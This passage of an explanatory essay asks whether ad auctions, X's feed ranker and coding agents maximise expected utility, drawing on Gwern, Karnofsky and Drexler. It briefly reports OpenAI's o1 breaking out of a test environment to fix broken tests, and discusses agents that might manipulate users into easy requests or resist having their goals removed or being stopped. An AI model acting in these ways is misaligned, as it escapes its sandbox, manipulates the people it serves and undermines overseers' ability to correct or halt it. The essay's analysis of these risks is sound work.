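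Meta's auction has a simpler rule, which companies that sell advertising software have written out for their customers. The ad with the highest total value wins, according to Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*, and Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction* gives the formula as roughly

$$\text{total value}=\text{bid}\times\text{estimated action rate}+\text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is the probability that showing this person the ad will lead to what the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram* explains that trained models estimate this probability. The advertiser chooses the bid, the goal and the budget, which are among the settings listed in Meta's *Bidding*. The quality score draws on feedback such as how often people hide the ad.

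Suppose two ads compete for one place in someone's feed:

| | Running shoes | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for a purchase | 20 dollars | 8 dollars |
| Estimated chance of a purchase | 0.5% | 2% |
| Bid × chance | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Ad quality | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Total value | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The tent wins, although its seller bid less than half as much. If the model had predicted a 1% chance of selling the shoes, their total would have been 0.21 and they would have won.

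The bid multiplied by the chance of a purchase is an expected utility, where a purchase is worth the bid and no purchase is worth nothing. The quality score adds a fixed amount for showing the ad, whether or not anyone buys. The system estimates this total for each competing ad and picks the highest, so within a single auction it explicitly maximises expected utility. But advertisers set most of the utilities through their bids, which they can change.

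### How X orders a feed

Social networks rank ordinary posts in a similar way. Twitter published its formula in 2023, and after changing its name to X it released newer versions of the code. In the release of May 2026, X describes a transformer that looks at what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how likely that user is to respond to a new post in each of various ways. A short program then calculates

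$$\text{score}=\sum_i w_i\,P(\text{response}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that people at X have given to response $i$. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocking or reporting has a negative one. The program sorts the posts by score and keeps the highest.

A larger release in August 2026 included the weights themselves. X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's reading of the new code with help from AI, counts about sixty predictions for each post. It gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. With made-up probabilities for two posts, a joke and a question, these four weights give:

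| Response | Weight | Joke: probability | Joke: contribution | Question: probability | Question: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Score | | | 0.057 | | 0.128 |

The question ranks higher, though the user is less likely to like it. Its score is the average total weight of the responses this user would give, even if someone who replies is also more likely to press "like", because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

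These weights apply to predictions about one user, not to counts of what other users have done. Some people were therefore wrong to conclude, after the weights became public, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The weights are also not a pure measure of how much X values each response. According to JOPR, the code includes an explanation that rare responses have larger weights partly because they would otherwise hardly affect the ranking. In a true utility function, an outcome's value would not depend on how rare it is.

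X's program also adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in the feed by 0.625 and that of the third by 0.4375, so that no single author dominates. If the question were its author's third post, its score would fall to 0.056, just below the joke's, so its rank would depend on which other posts were available. Adding a poor investment could similarly change the language models' choice between two better ones. The program also multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and spreads out posts that are too similar. The final feed is therefore only roughly in order of expected value.

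The score covers a user's likely responses to one post, not whether the feed will leave that user bored or angry next week. X's programmers did write one rule with a longer-term purpose. It can raise a little-seen post by a little-known author to about fifteenth place so that X can learn whether people like it. The networks in the gambling games had no such rule and had to learn to try unfamiliar machines.

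Before DragonGod's post, Facebook (2021) described a similar system, in which neural networks learn several predictions together to work out which posts will matter most to each person. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, one current prediction is how long someone will spend looking at a post. Pressing "Show less" on a post temporarily lowers its ranking score and the scores of similar posts.

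### Maximising without being an agent

Few people would call a feed ranker an agent. Users' latest likes affect its next predictions, but it doesn't show one post now to prepare for a later one. So the most lucrative AI systems of 2022 broadly fit the first half of DragonGod's claim, because they weren't agents, but contradict the second, because they chose by expected value.

However, these systems are poor evidence that training produces maximisers. The network learns to make accurate predictions, and ordinary code multiplies them by weights, adds the results and sorts the posts by total, just as ordinary code compares moves in AlphaZero. The system's values are even easier to change than AlphaZero's. X's network predicts each response separately, so changing the weights in that code would reorder the feed at once, whereas AlphaZero's network would need retraining to value a draw differently.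 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change these weights often.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. Karnofsky called it a tool and said it has no utility that it seeks to maximise. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity and reports the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

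Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what happens after the calculation, so a tool can also be a maximiser. By the same test, the ad auction is an agent, because it shows the winning ad without asking anyone first. But his deeper point applies to the auction too, since a system can maximise a quantity within one choice without having any aim that lasts beyond that choice. Tricking a driver into taking a route would not raise the score Google Maps gives that route, just as making people easier to sell to next year would not raise the auction's score for the current ad.

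### From answering to carrying out tasks

Someone using GPT-3 in 2022 typed some text and received a continuation. By 2026, a user might ask a coding agent to find out why a shop's payment page fails. The agent reads the program's files, changes a line, runs the program, gets a new error and tries something else. Software around the language model carries out each command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The system is an agent in the basic sense that it acts and uses the results to choose its next action. Most of its skill comes from text prediction and training on graded tasks.

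METR records how long skilled people need for various tasks, then estimates the task length at which such an agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

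The growth is enormous, but the figures have limits. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works, and the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say how much further the best models have gone. The measure covers only whether a model finishes a task, so a model with a one-month horizon could still have no aim left once the task was done.

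The most capable commercial systems now work as agents, though ranking ads and posts may still earn more money. DragonGod's premise about agents was roughly right in 2022 but no longer holds for frontier systems. The narrower claim that more training on text would never turn a text predictor into an agent could still be true, because developers made these agents with additional software and a different kind of training.

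Agents may now also work on the ranking models. *How Meta Uses AI to Automate Ads Ranking* (Fernandez, 2026), a marketing agency's account, describes an agent that helps Meta run experiments on its ad-ranking models. Engineers used to do this mostly by hand. They would propose a change, start a training run, wait days for the result and work out what had gone wrong.

### Why tools might give way to agents

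Gwern argued in 2016, long before coding agents were a product, that the market would turn AI tools into agents because people mostly want results rather than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit. If a machine can deliver the result, a competitor that only gives advice will lose customers.

Keeping a person involved also limits the benefit of a faster machine. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes. However fast the program becomes, decisions can never take less than half as long as before. This is Amdahl's law. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

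$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f$ at one half, this factor can never exceed 2.

Chess went through the whole change in a couple of decades. In matches where people could consult programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program propose moves and picked among them. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

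According to the second half of the argument, a system should learn and predict better if it can choose which data to learn from or how long to think about a question. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because an agent can choose to only report its answer. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It therefore compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but training may not find either of them.

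Events since 2022 have mostly supported the economic half. Companies first sold language models as chatbots, and within a few years were selling them as agents that carry out tasks. But an agent that writes code faster doesn't speed up the steps that people still do themselves.

Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of releasing a program, and an agent makes it four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole job becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The other 60% might be deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved. On Gwern's argument, this limit gives companies a reason to hand those steps to agents too. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow companies down.

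A participant in a forum discussion of this argument, who worked in high-frequency trading, said that the industry uses some of the most autonomous programs anywhere but tightly limits what they may do. The participant saw a lot of room between a system that only advises and one that pursues a single utility function everywhere. The trading programs show that a system can act without a person making each decision and still be limited in what it may do.

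Gwern also uses "agent" much more broadly than "expected utility maximiser", and counts a network's choice of which part of a picture to examine closely as an action. A market can increasingly reward this kind of agency without rewarding systems for having a single, stable utility function.

### Drexler's alternative

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that highly capable AI could instead take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design circuits. Developing new services could itself be a service, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any single agent having self-improvement as a goal.

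Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but he argued that very advanced AI abilities didn't require giving any system broad, long-term goals. An agent could be one more service, with a defined job and a stopping point. He thought writing on AI risk was wrong to treat an all-purpose maximiser as the natural form these abilities would take.

One part of this picture does not match the current market. Companies now sell a few general models that can translate a document, repair a program and plan a trip, rather than the great variety of specialised systems Drexler expected. A coding agent and a research assistant sold as separate products may use the same weights.

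Drexler's account of tasks has been more accurate. Companies mostly sell these models' work by the job or by subscription, and the work is bounded by the customer's request, a limit on computing and a set of permissions. The coding agent that repaired the shop's payment page was finished once the page worked. Commercial agents are general-purpose, as Gwern expected, but they mostly do bounded jobs, as Drexler expected.

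One critic of the economic argument expected tools and agents to specialise, with large models trained on fixed text supplying most of the intelligence and agents using it. Developers still begin with text prediction, but they then train the same model to act, so the predicted separation between tools and agents hasn't held up well.

### Whether a bounded agent is a maximiser

Suppose a customer asks a coding agent on Monday to add a chat window to a website, and on Tuesday asks it to remove the window. The agent works hard at both tasks. A maximiser whose utility function ranked websites with chat windows higher would resist removing the window on Tuesday, or at least would have tried on Monday to make it hard to remove. An agent that takes its goal from the prompt does neither, because the goal of adding the window ended with Monday's session.

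If this agent maximised something more general, such as the number of requests it completes, it would have a lasting aim that affected how it treated its customers. Gwern relays the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a machine built to answer questions might manipulate people into asking easy ones. An agent that maximised completed requests would have the same incentive, because ten trivial requests would count for more than one hard one. An agent that pursues only the current request has no incentive to influence the next one. Researchers could test which kind an agent is by giving it chances to influence its future workload and seeing whether it takes them.

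A system can also pursue its aim very hard within narrow limits. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* notes that superhuman chess programs already do so, without preferences about anything beyond the game. But a chess program can't break the rules of chess, whereas a coding agent works on a real computer, where the limits of its task are often set only by instructions in a prompt.

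Yudkowsky and Soares think those limits won't last. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that developers are building agents because customers want them, and that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. o1 persisted beyond what its developers intended, but this isn't evidence of a lasting goal, because it was still trying to complete the task it had been given.

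The commercial version of this argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on an agent escaping anything. Customers would rather hand over a month's work than an hour's. Suppose an agent has an advertising budget of 900 dollars, and each sale costs 9 dollars in advertising on Monday and 6 on Tuesday. If the agent values Monday's sales twice as much as Tuesday's, it will spend everything on Monday and make 100 sales. If it values every sale equally, it will wait until Tuesday and make 150. A grader that rewards total sales at the end of the month will favour the agent that values every sale equally.

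So demand for longer tasks pushes agents towards one property of a maximiser, which is keeping the same preferences from one choice to the next. A company might eventually want an agent to run its advertising indefinitely, and that task would have no end date after which the agent could drop its aim.

But the same model may be selling running shoes for one business and tents for another, and it is useful to both only if it doesn't carry a preference for shoes into the tent campaign. Each customer will also want to change the goal, cut the budget or stop the campaign halfway. So customers who want a persistent agent also want one that gives up its goal when told to. Developers can train for both, but a month-long task gives a grader many opportunities to reward persistence and perhaps only one to reward stopping.
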